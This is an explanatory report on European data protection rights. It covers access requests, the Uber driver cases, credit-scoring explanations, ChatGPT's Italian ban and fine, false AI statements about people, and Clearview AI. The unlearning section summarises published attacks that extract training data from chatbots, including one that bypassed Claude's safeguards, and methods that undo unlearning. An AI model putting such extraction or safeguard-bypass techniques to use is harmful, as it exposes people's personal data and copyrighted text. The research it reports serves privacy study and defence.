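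For *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019, before and after the GDPR began to apply. Depending on the round, vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, and about a fifth to a quarter of vendors could not be reached or did not reply. The share of good answers fell again after the GDPR began to apply, which suggests that some companies had made an effort for the deadline and then relaxed.

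The EDPB's findings were milder. In 2024 it coordinated a check in which 32 supervisory authorities asked 1,185 controllers about access requests. Two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high. Large controllers and those that received many requests tended to do better than small ones. The authorities also found controllers that had no written procedure, demanded too much proof of identity, or applied the exceptions too broadly.

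These results conflict less than they seem to, because the authorities relied largely on what controllers told them, while the researchers examined what controllers sent when people asked for their data. A questionnaire can show that a company has a download tool and a team to answer letters, but it is a poor way to find out that the tool omits data, which is the recurring fault at large companies.

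| Controller | Start of the case | The problem | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, "Hive" data warehouse | 2018 | A user could not get his data from an internal store | Draft decision with fines of up to €430 million; Meta lost a court challenge to it in May 2026 |
| YouTube | January 2019 | A fraction of the data, with no purposes, recipients or storage periods | Austrian authority ordered the company to comply in August 2025 |
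| Tinder | January 2020 | Some categories missing, others only in summary | Fines of €11 million in November 2026; the operator will appeal |
| WetterOnline, a weather app | 2025 | No data, because answering would take "disproportionate effort" | Complaint pending |
| Swedbank | 2025 | No account of how it set a customer's interest rate, which it called a trade secret | Complaint pending |

The complaints against YouTube, WetterOnline and Swedbank come from noyb's annual report, and noyb presumably picks cases it expects to win, so they do not show how the average company behaves. The Irish authority itself began the Tinder case. According to EDPB's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026), Tinder's operator offered its tool as a way to "request a copy" of personal data without making clear that some data were missing. Rijo's *Ireland's DPC fines Tinder operator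 €11m over incomplete data downloads* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of users received such copies. Their files looked complete, so hardly any of them would have had a reason to complain.

noyb also calculates that only 1.3% of the cases before European authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. In the Netherlands the figure was 0.03%. This is weak evidence about access, because an authority can get someone their data with a letter or an order and never impose a fine. The time these cases take is more telling. A person who wants to know in March why a bank turned them down has little use for an answer seven years later.

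The Hive case complicates Delacroix and Lawrence's argument, because one man's complaint may change how Meta answers everyone's access requests. The Irish authority's draft decision includes an order about Meta's general access practices as well as the fines. Meta argued that the authority had unlawfully turned an individual complaint into an inquiry covering the whole European Economic Area. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026), Ms Justice Siobhán Phelan rejected this argument, holding that a single user's complaint can raise systemic issues and that the authority's powers extend to them. A person acting alone can therefore have a large effect if a regulator takes up the case, but the complainant can't control whether it does, and eight years later he still has no final decision.

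### The drivers go to court in Amsterdam

Worker Info Exchange is a British non-profit founded by James Farrar, a former Uber driver, to help people get data about their work. In July 2020 it backed a first group of drivers, most of them British, who took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European base. Drivers later brought a case against Ola, an Indian rival that also operated in Britain. The GDPR gives no organisation an express right to make access requests for its members, so the drivers sued as individuals, supported by Worker Info Exchange and their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union.

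The drivers asked for passengers' ratings, staff notes about them, and the scores the companies used to detect fraud. They also wanted to know how software matched drivers with passengers, set their pay and closed their accounts. These are working conditions, which an employee could normally learn from a contract or a manager. A driver knows what a trip paid but not why the app offered it to them, or what it would have paid someone else.

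Worker Info Exchange planned to pool the drivers' data in what it called a data trust, so that the drivers could bargain with Uber and Ola. The companies argued that this plan made the requests an abuse of the right of access. They said the right exists so that people can check whether a controller is processing their data lawfully, whereas the drivers wanted data to use against them in a labour dispute.

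In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court rejected the argument. It held that people do not have to give reasons for an access request, and that having a further use for the data does not make the request an abuse. The EU's Court of Justice later took the same view in *FT v DW*, where a patient wanted dental records to make a claim against the dentist. For anyone who wants to found a data trust, this is the most important point in the drivers' cases, because a trust would use the data to bargain. This rule may not last, because the European Commission has proposed to limit access requests made for other purposes.

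The drivers were less successful in getting the data itself. The court ordered the companies to hand over some of it, including ratings in a form that did not identify passengers, but found several requests too vague. The Austrian Supreme Court was more favourable to data subjects in Schrems's case. It held that a controller with a great deal of data may ask a person to narrow the request, but can't refuse access because the person declines. That seems the better rule, since drivers can hardly specify records they don't know exist.

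The hardest question was which decisions were automated and significant enough to fall under Article 22. For those decisions, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2021 the District Court found that Ola's automated deductions clearly qualified. The software took money from drivers' earnings for trips it classed as invalid, and nobody reviewed the deductions, so Ola had to explain the main criteria. Uber's system for matching drivers and passengers was also automatic, but the judges did not think its effects were significant enough. They also accepted Uber's account that employees had made the decisions to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud.

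The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed this on 4 April 2023. It held that software that allocates trips and sets fares significantly affects drivers because it determines their income. It also found that the employees who supposedly decided on the dismissals had played little more than a symbolic part, since Uber had not shown what they knew, what they were qualified to judge or whether they had any real influence on the result. The court ruled that trade secrets did not excuse the companies from explaining the main factors.

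Both courts applied Article 22 but required different amounts of proof. The article protects nobody if a company can satisfy it by having an employee click "confirm". The appeal court required evidence that a person could have decided otherwise. Only Uber had that evidence, so it made sense to put the burden of proof on Uber.

Uber did not immediately give the drivers the information after they won. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained the dismissal of two drivers, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties, which had built up at €4,000 a day. That is a small sum for Uber, but more than a thousand times what Schrems received. The penalties also grew with each day of delay, whereas regulators usually impose GDPR fines years after the breach.

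Another group of Uber drivers, more than 170 of them in France, complained to the French data protection authority instead. They did so through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, and the authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart. In January 2024 the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €10 million for making it needlessly complicated to request data, and for not telling drivers clearly how long it kept their data or which countries outside Europe it sent the data to.

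The best evidence for pooling data comes from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), in which Reuben Binns and colleagues worked with British drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. The study compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, under which software sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. After the change, pay fell, Uber's share of the fare rose, drivers spent more time waiting, and their earnings became more unequal. No driver could have learned this from their own data alone. Someone whose income drops by 8% may blame a quiet month or a new competitor, but that explanation becomes less plausible when the same thing happens to most of 258 people.

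The drivers in the study volunteered, so they may have had more reason than others to be dissatisfied, and comparing two periods cannot fully separate the effect of a new pay system from other changes in the market. Uber has the data on every driver and could settle the matter. Even so, the study gave the drivers figures to support a challenge. In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange sent Uber a formal demand to stop setting pay in this way, as a first step towards a collective claim in the Dutch courts.

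The first drivers had a judgment within eight months and an appeal ruling in under three years, while Schrems waited six years for a trial court to rule on his access claim. Schrems had combined that claim with many others, about consent, advertising and who was the controller of his Facebook page, and Austrian courts had spent years on whether they could hear him at all. The drivers used a shorter Dutch procedure, and a single driver with the same lawyer might have been just as quick as the group.

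Acting together let the drivers share the cost and compare their files, but it has not yet given them much bargaining power. Uber had to explain some of its decisions to some drivers, but it did not have to change the rates. Delacroix and Lawrence hoped that a trust could threaten to withdraw its members' data. Drivers can't make that threat while they keep working, because every trip produces more data.

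noyb itself has drawn a lesson from its founder's experience. It now calls collective redress its "primary new approach to enforcement" and is preparing a first case, against the Austrian credit agency CRIF. noyb's *‘Shadow database’ scandal* (2026) announces a formal warning to the German agency SCHUFA and a list for people interested in a class action.

### What counts as an explanation

The leading case on automated decisions was already named after SCHUFA. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it explained in general terms how scoring works but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied a number and the bank refused the loan.

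In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could not have explained the score to the woman because it had not calculated it, and the agency that could explain it would have owed her nothing. By the same reasoning, if a hospital relied heavily on an outside company's ranking of job applicants, that company could not avoid Article 22 by pointing out that the hospital signs the rejection letters.

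Automated scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, such as explicit consent. The court left German judges to decide whether a German statute provided a valid exception. The Austrian authority has since applied the ruling to the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated rating led an energy company to automatically refuse a customer. The authority ordered KSV1870 to explain the rating clearly and banned it from rating the customer by software alone without his consent.

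In the second case, a phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that the customer could demand a description of the procedure and principles the controller actually applied, so that they could understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person can't follow them. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

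Suppose Ines, the nurse in Ghent, applies for a phone contract. The credit agency starts everyone at 500 points and adds 10 for each year at the current address, up to five years. It deducts 40 for each missed payment in the past three years and 10 for each recent loan application. The phone company accepts anyone with at least 480 points. Ines has lived at her address for one year, has one missed payment on record and recently applied for three loans, so her score is 500 + 10 − 40 − 30 = 440.

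| The agency's reply | Is it sufficient? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It assesses creditworthiness with recognised statistical methods, using payment history, address data and credit activity | No | Every applicant could get the same reply, and Ines cannot tell what counted against her |
| It sends the source code and a list of all the weights | No | The reply is complete, but she cannot understand it |
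| She scored 440 and needed 480. The missed payment cost her 40 points, the loan applications cost 30, and her year at the address earned 10. Without the missed payment she would have been accepted; without the loan applications she would still have been refused | Probably | She knows which data counted, how much, and what would have changed the result |

From the third reply, Ines learns that this one entry cost her the contract, and if she never missed a payment, she knows to use her right to rectification. The Court of Justice sees enabling such corrections as a main purpose of access, and the Austrian Supreme Court quoted it on this point in Schrems's case. But Schrems had not asked Meta to explain the logic of any automated decision, so the ruling does not test how well a social network could do so.

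Ines could almost certainly understand this toy formula in full because it has only three inputs. A model with 300 inputs that affect one another would be harder to understand. An agency could truthfully tell her that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, though dozens of other small changes might have been enough too. The agency would then choose which changes to mention, and it might prefer those that reflect badly on her to those that reflect badly on the model. The standard also requires only an explanation, not a justification, so Ines may learn that moving house counted against her and still have no way to challenge whether it should.

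Controllers can still claim trade secrets, but they no longer decide the matter themselves. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, they must give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. This weakens Swedbank's position in its dispute over interest rates, which is still before the Swedish authority. noyb argues that the formula can hardly be secret, because it appears in an EU directive.

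A group could learn more from these explanations than its members could separately. If a trust compared the replies of Ines and a colleague whose only difference was having no missed payment, it would see that one missed payment lowers the score by 40 points. Several hundred replies might reveal most of the formula and any sign that it treated night workers or recent immigrants worse than others. Companies can fairly object that people who know a fraud filter in detail can learn to avoid it. That is a reason to let an authority or a trustee under a duty of confidentiality see more than the public does.

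### Rights for workers' representatives

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives workers' representatives some of what the drivers fought for. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as Uber. Before such a company introduces software to monitor workers or make decisions about them, it must give their representatives detailed information about the software. It must also share its data protection impact assessment with the representatives and involve them in evaluating the software's effects at least every two years.

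Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons, and if the worker or their representative asks for a review, it must send a reasoned answer within two weeks. Uber's dismissed drivers needed almost three years and two courts to establish that they were owed an explanation. Workers can also take their data with them, including ratings. The directive bans some kinds of processing, such as analysing private conversations or trying to predict whether someone will join a union.

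Representatives can bring in an expert, and a company with more than 250 workers in the country pays for that expert, within reason. This addresses the shortage of time and expertise that Delacroix and Lawrence describe. A union of 3,000 drivers would not have to find a statistician among its members or send 3,000 access requests to learn how the pay system works.

These are mainly rights to information and consultation. A company can consult the representatives and still introduce a system they oppose. Self-employed workers' representatives also receive much of the information, but the duty to consult applies only to employees. The directive therefore requires countries to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the company directs and controls the work, though the company can try to rebut this presumption.

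Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Unlike the GDPR, a directive cannot impose duties on a private company by itself. Drivers in a country that missed the deadline can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, and perhaps sue the state for damages, but they cannot yet rely on the new rights against Uber. Spain has had part of this in place since 2021, when it began requiring companies to tell works councils about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions. The directive does not cover the British drivers who began the litigation, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

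People who train AI systems for a living may also need these rights. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announces five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, which runs Outlier, a platform that pays people for work developers use to train their models. Ines is in a weaker position than these workers. If a developer trains a model on her posts, she has supplied material without working for anyone, so no representative has a right to be consulted on her behalf.

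## Correcting and erasing personal data in ChatGPT

People who find out what a company holds about them often want to correct or delete it. In an ordinary database, the company can do this by changing or removing a row. A language model has no row for Ines, the nurse in Ghent, even if its developer trained it on her posts. Since 2023, regulators, noyb and OpenAI have been arguing, mostly over ChatGPT, about what the rights to rectification and erasure require when the data is in a language model.

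### Italy's block and its conditions

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a bug showed users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers. Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante, began an investigation. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) shows that it soon became more concerned that OpenAI had not properly told people that it trained on their data, had shown no legal basis for doing so, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed the service there.

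On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to explain its training to everyone affected, including people who had never used ChatGPT, and let them object. It had to stop relying on contract as its legal basis for training on users' data and choose either consent or legitimate interests instead. It also had to let people correct false data about themselves or, if correction was technically impossible, have the data erased.

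OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis and reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. For correcting personal data, it offered only an email address, a form and further research. Still, the block achieved much in a month. OpenAI later confirmed that people without an account could not opt out until the Garante intervened.

The fine took much longer, and the Garante did not announce it until 20 December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. OpenAI was fined €15 million, or 1.58% of its 2023 turnover, which is less than six days' income. The Garante attributed €9 million of this to three linked failures, over legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 to OpenAI's failure to report the data breach to it.

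The remaining €5.68 million was for breaching the ninth condition, which required OpenAI to agree with the Garante on a publicity campaign. The campaign had to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could ask for deletion. OpenAI instead arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers, without agreeing the content first. Fining this nearly 18 times as heavily as the unreported breach makes sense because a deletion form is useless to people who don't know they might need one.

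The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis for the training before it began. It did not rule out legitimate interests as a possible basis. The company's first draft assessment dated from February 2023, and a second document was undated. OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch, and that it had not expected a free "research preview" to become a mass product. The first argument has some force for the early training, but the second has little, because a company's duties do not depend on whether it expected its product to succeed.

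The Garante referred the accuracy question to the Irish authority, along with other breaches it considered ongoing. The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete a model or a training set, so ChatGPT would have stayed the same even if the fine had been upheld.

### How the fine fell

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante had lost the power to make it. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. The Garante formally charged the company on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment, and so became the lead authority.

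The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that set up in the EU during an investigation. Under that opinion, the case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing breaches, so it could keep cases about breaches that had ended. The judge replied that continuing breaches were only the opinion's main example. The Garante's approach would also require a court to examine the breach before it knew which authority could investigate it. The judge decided the case on this ground without examining OpenAI's other nine, and so did not find that the training was lawful.

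*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, warns that nobody may now be able to punish OpenAI for what it did when it launched ChatGPT, because the Irish authority's power comes from an OpenAI establishment that did not exist at the time. It gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU office. If DeepSeek opened one a month before the first fine, all those cases could collapse.

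This gap is a real risk, but not an automatic result of the ruling. Under the EDPB opinion, a transferred case should continue before the lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not deal with earlier conduct. But nobody has tested this, and the Irish authority would be starting on events now more than three years old. PPC Land (2026) points out that OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach. OpenAI told the Garante that it had already been setting it up, and the court made no finding about its motives. Whatever the motive, a controller could change its regulator halfway through a case, which no data subject can do.

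### False statements about real people

noyb has pressed the question of accuracy in two complaints. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was Max Schrems. ChatGPT had got his date of birth wrong. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then decided that the case was not Austria's alone. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and that it was still pending about a year later.

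The second complaint is more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children and tried to kill the third. In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority, asking it to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. Like the first, this case has gone to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

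OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that web search had since made the service more accurate. ChatGPT has stopped repeating the false story about Holmen. But search only adds text to the model's input before it answers, and does not change what the model learned in training. Without search, the same model might still generate a false claim that Holmen committed a crime.

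When OpenAI cannot correct a statement about a person, it offers to keep that person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. noyb objects that the GDPR gives people rights to both correction and erasure, and that OpenAI cannot choose between them on a person's behalf (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). This objection seems right for someone like Schrems, a public figure who wants one wrong date fixed and would gain little from being left out of ChatGPT's answers.

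noyb's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli goes further in Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*, arguing that a company may not hide false information while still processing it internally. That works if the model learned the falsehood from a web page. If it made the story up while answering, there may be no stored falsehood to remove, and preventing the answer is most of what a correction could achieve. Pesch notes that it is hard to tell the two apart without full access to the training data, which only the developer has.

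Erasing personal data can make ChatGPT's output about a person less accurate. If ChatGPT invents a story that Ines lost her job for stealing medication, removing her posts from the training data would not remove the story, because it was never in them. The removal would also leave more gaps in the model's information about her, which it could fill with invented details.

### Why a model cannot simply forget a post

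During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word or part of a word with the real one, and measures the error. It then slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce that error. Ines's post therefore leads to tiny changes in a huge number of parameters, which other people's posts also change.

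The developer cannot simply subtract the effect of Ines's post after training. In a toy model, a single parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each post's target in turn. Ines's post has a target of 1, and her colleague Bram's has a target of 2.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| After Ines's post | 0.5 |
| After Bram's post | 1.25 |
| After subtracting the 0.5 that Ines's post added | 0.75 |
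| Trained on Bram's post alone | 1 |

Subtraction gives the wrong answer because Bram's post had a smaller effect after hers than it would have had by itself. In a real model, every later training step likewise depends on the earlier ones. The sure method is to retrain from the start without her post.

Usually the trace is only statistical, and nobody could read her post from it. But models also *memorise* some passages and can reproduce them word for word. Getting such text out with suitable prompts is called *extraction*. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to produce training text instead. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with people's contact details.

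OpenAI told the Garante that its models learn only from information that appears several times on the web, which should protect ordinary people. Repetition makes memorisation much more likely, but it is not always necessary. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) got OpenAI's older GPT-2 to output names and contact details that appeared in only one training document. The risk that a model will memorise Ines's single post is therefore low, but a developer cannot assume it is zero.

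### Retraining, unlearning and filters

OpenAI told the Garante that when it accepts an erasure request, it stops ChatGPT from giving out the information and filters it from the training data of future models. To correct a false statement, OpenAI said it tries further training aimed at the error and uses an output filter if that fails. These measures don't remove the data from the model already in use.

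| Method | Cost | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | A full training run, or little extra if the developer waits for its next model | Removes the data's influence | Copies elsewhere, and similar data about other people |
| Approximate unlearning | A small fraction of a training run | Makes the model much less likely to produce the information | Often much of the information, in a form that others can recover |
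| Output filter | Very little | Stops most users from seeing the information | Everything in the model |

Retraining a model for each erasure request is unaffordable. If a training run costs €50 million and 10,000 people a year ask for erasure, retraining for each one would cost €500 billion a year. Removing all 10,000 people's data from the next model's training data costs very little by comparison, so the practical issue is how long the old model stays in use.

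Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid the wait. A common method trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text, while continuing ordinary training on other text to protect its general ability. Measured by the model's answers, this can work quite well. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models treated with such methods kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter with less precision, as people routinely do to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%.

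Rounding explains the result. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.62 to 0.58, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.6 in both cases, and the change disappears. Unlearning makes only small changes because larger ones would damage the rest of the model.

A little extra training can also restore what a model has unlearned. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. Leaving the data out from the start is far harder to reverse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues filtered dangerous biological information from the training data, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to put it back. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

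Both studies concern dangerous knowledge, and one nurse's post may be easier to remove than a branch of biology. The attacks also require access to the model's parameters, which ChatGPT's users do not have. For a closed service, unlearning combined with a filter may be adequate protection against casually curious users. That protection is much weaker for a model like Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and alter.

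Filters can fail even in closed services. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues tried to extract famous books from commercial chatbots. After they bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reproduced nearly 96% of one novel almost word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4% before refusing to continue. Filters therefore vary widely, and a model that refuses to reproduce a text may still contain it. These results may not apply to Ines's post, which doesn't appear all over the web as famous novels do.

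### Does the model contain personal data?

Ines can ask the developer to erase her data from the model if the model itself contains them. Otherwise, her rights cover the training set and the answers but not the model.

In July 2024 the Hamburg authority published a discussion paper arguing that language models contain no personal data. A model stores fragments of words and numerical relations between them, and in the authority's view these do not relate to an identifiable person. On that view, storing a model would not be processing personal data, and unlawful training would not by itself make later use of the model unlawful. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the Garante that April, saying that text is "dematerialised" once the developer has split it into fragments for training.

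The format of the data is a weak argument that a model contains no personal data, because every digital file consists of numbers. A compressed photo contains nothing that looks like a face until a program decodes it, yet it can be personal data. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, more sensibly bases its test on how likely someone is to extract the information. A developer that calls its model anonymous must have evidence, such as records of how the model withstood extraction attacks. Without it, the data protection authority may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB also said that models built to provide information about particular people cannot be anonymous.

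Pesch reports that the Hamburg commissioner dropped this thesis at the Cologne hearing in May 2025. That November, a Munich court reached a similar conclusion in a copyright case brought by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics memorised by a model are copies, even though they exist only as values spread across its parameters. The legal question is different in copyright law, but the technical facts are the same.

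Hamburg's thesis was probably right about most but not all people in the training data. A model may have memorised a politician's biography but nothing traceable to Ines. The EDPB's test applies to the model as a whole, so one extractable phone number could make the entire model personal data. That is strict, but a separate test for each person would require Ines to prove that the model had memorised her post, which only the developer could readily check.

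### When unlawful training should cost the model

Opinion 28/2024 also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the developer keeps using it, the authority must decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. That breach may count against the developer when it relies on legitimate interests again.

The rule that the breach stops mattering once the model is anonymous protects Ines from leaks, but the developer could still train on her posts illegally, remove every trace that anyone could extract, and keep the better product. The authority could fine it for the training, but a fine of six days' income is small compared with the value of a successful model.

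The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete algorithms they developed with misused personal data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app. Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for many of them. The company had also used their photos to develop face recognition technology for business customers. The FTC ordered it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, along with face data it had collected without consent. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms it had derived from children's data collected without their parents' permission, and paid $1.5 million.

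Under these orders, the companies lost their models because of how they had obtained the data, whether or not anyone could extract a photo or a child's weight from the models. Everalbum paid no fine, so it kept whatever it had already earned. Both companies agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed them on a developer that contested them.

European authorities have a similar power. Under the EDPB's opinion, they can order the erasure of the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, where this is not possible, of the whole dataset or the model itself, if the order is proportionate. Ordering OpenAI to delete ChatGPT for training it on one post by Ines would clearly be disproportionate, because hundreds of millions of people would lose a service over data that made no measurable difference to it.

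In harder cases, it makes more sense to ask whether the controller would have had a comparable product without the unlawful data than to measure that data's share of the training set. A few thousand stolen patient conversations might make up a thousandth of 1% of a medical chatbot's training text and still be the reason it works. Everalbum probably would not have had a comparable product without the data, since it needed users' faces. Deception should also count, because a company that misled people has a weaker claim to keep the product than one that misjudged a disputed legal basis.

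Under this test, the largest controllers would be the safest from deletion, because the more people's data a developer takes, the less any one person's contribution matters and the more users depend on the product by the time an authority decides. An authority can reduce this advantage by considering all the unlawful data together. It can also set a date for the developer to retire the model instead of ordering it to switch the model off at once, since developers replace their models often anyway. The order would have to keep the unlawful data out of the successor and stop the developer from training it on the old model's answers. Otherwise the developer would keep much of what it gained from the unlawful data. The order would come too late for a model that people had already downloaded.

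A temporary ban is often the better first step, because the authority can lift it as soon as the company complies. Italy's ban on ChatGPT took effect ten days after the bug and kept OpenAI out of the country until it made changes. Deletion is appropriate when a controller built its product on data it could never have obtained honestly.

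## Clearview AI and the enforcement of fines abroad

Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, built its product on people's photos without asking them. European authorities have fined it roughly €100 million and ordered it to delete data. It has challenged hardly any of these decisions and paid none of the fines, according to *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*, an article by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

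### A search engine for faces

Clearview's crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, collect pictures of faces from public websites and social media. Software converts each face into a *facial vector*, a list of numbers that is much the same for different photos of one person. When a client uploads a photo, the system computes its vector and returns the stored pictures with the most similar vectors, along with links to the pages they came from. noyb reports that Clearview claims to have more than 60 billion photos.

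Suppose a vector has only three numbers. A frame from a security camera gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.1). A staff photo of Ines, the nurse in Ghent, on her hospital's website gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), a distance of 0.1 from the frame. A stranger's photo gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a distance of 0.9. A search for everything within 0.3 of the frame finds Ines's photo, and the caption gives her name. Real vectors are much longer. A client who accepts looser matches will also get photos of people who merely look like her.

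The linked pages can reveal personal relationships and political and religious affiliations, according to *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit on a settlement with the company. The ruling also records the lower court's observation that the database has helped solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused.

Ines has never dealt with Clearview, so she can't protect herself by refusing consent, negotiating a contract or leaving the service. She also can't change her face as she could change a password, so her only remaining protection is enforcement of the law against Clearview.

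### What the authorities decided

In May 2021 noyb, the British charity Privacy International and other groups complained about Clearview in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom. Clearview said it did not operate in the EU (Fortune, 2021). Because Clearview had no EU establishment, each national authority decided its own case.

The last column of the table gives the position as noyb described it in August 2026, with the British case updated to December.

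| Authority | Date | Fine | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete data on people in Italy, name an EU representative | Ignored; no appeal |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting and delete UK residents' data | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete | Ignored; no appeal |
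| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order | Stop collecting and delete within two months | Ignored; no appeal |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Erase the complainant's data, name an EU representative | Ignored; no appeal |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | End the breaches or pay up to €5.1 million more | Ignored; no appeal |

According to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), the complainant learned through an access request that Clearview held his image. The Austrian authority held that facial vectors are biometric data protected by Article 9 and that no exception applied. For any other data, it found that legitimate interests were the only possible legal basis, and that the man's privacy clearly outweighed the company's purely commercial interests. Meta passed the same balancing test in Cologne,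 partly because it had notified its users and let them object.

The Austrian order covers one man's data, and it would be hard to carry out permanently even if Clearview tried, because a crawler may find the same photos again the following week. To keep him out of the database, Clearview would have to store his facial vector and compare new photos with it.

A French official cannot seize a bank account in New York, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, although they often enforce foreign judgments that award damages to private people. Clearview has no known assets in Europe that an authority could seize instead.

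European authorities have more power over Clearview's customers than over the company itself. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the national police about €250,000 for using Clearview. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. These measures make Clearview very hard to sell in Europe, which protects Ines from a search by the police in Ghent, but they do not stop police in Texas from searching for her.

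### Does European law apply to Clearview?

Clearview appealed in the United Kingdom, which kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR when it left the EU. Like the original, the UK version covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the country. Clearview argues that it monitors nobody, and that it serves foreign police and security agencies, whose work British data protection law does not regulate. The idea behind this second argument is sensible, since few people would want a British regulator to supervise a murder investigation in Brazil.

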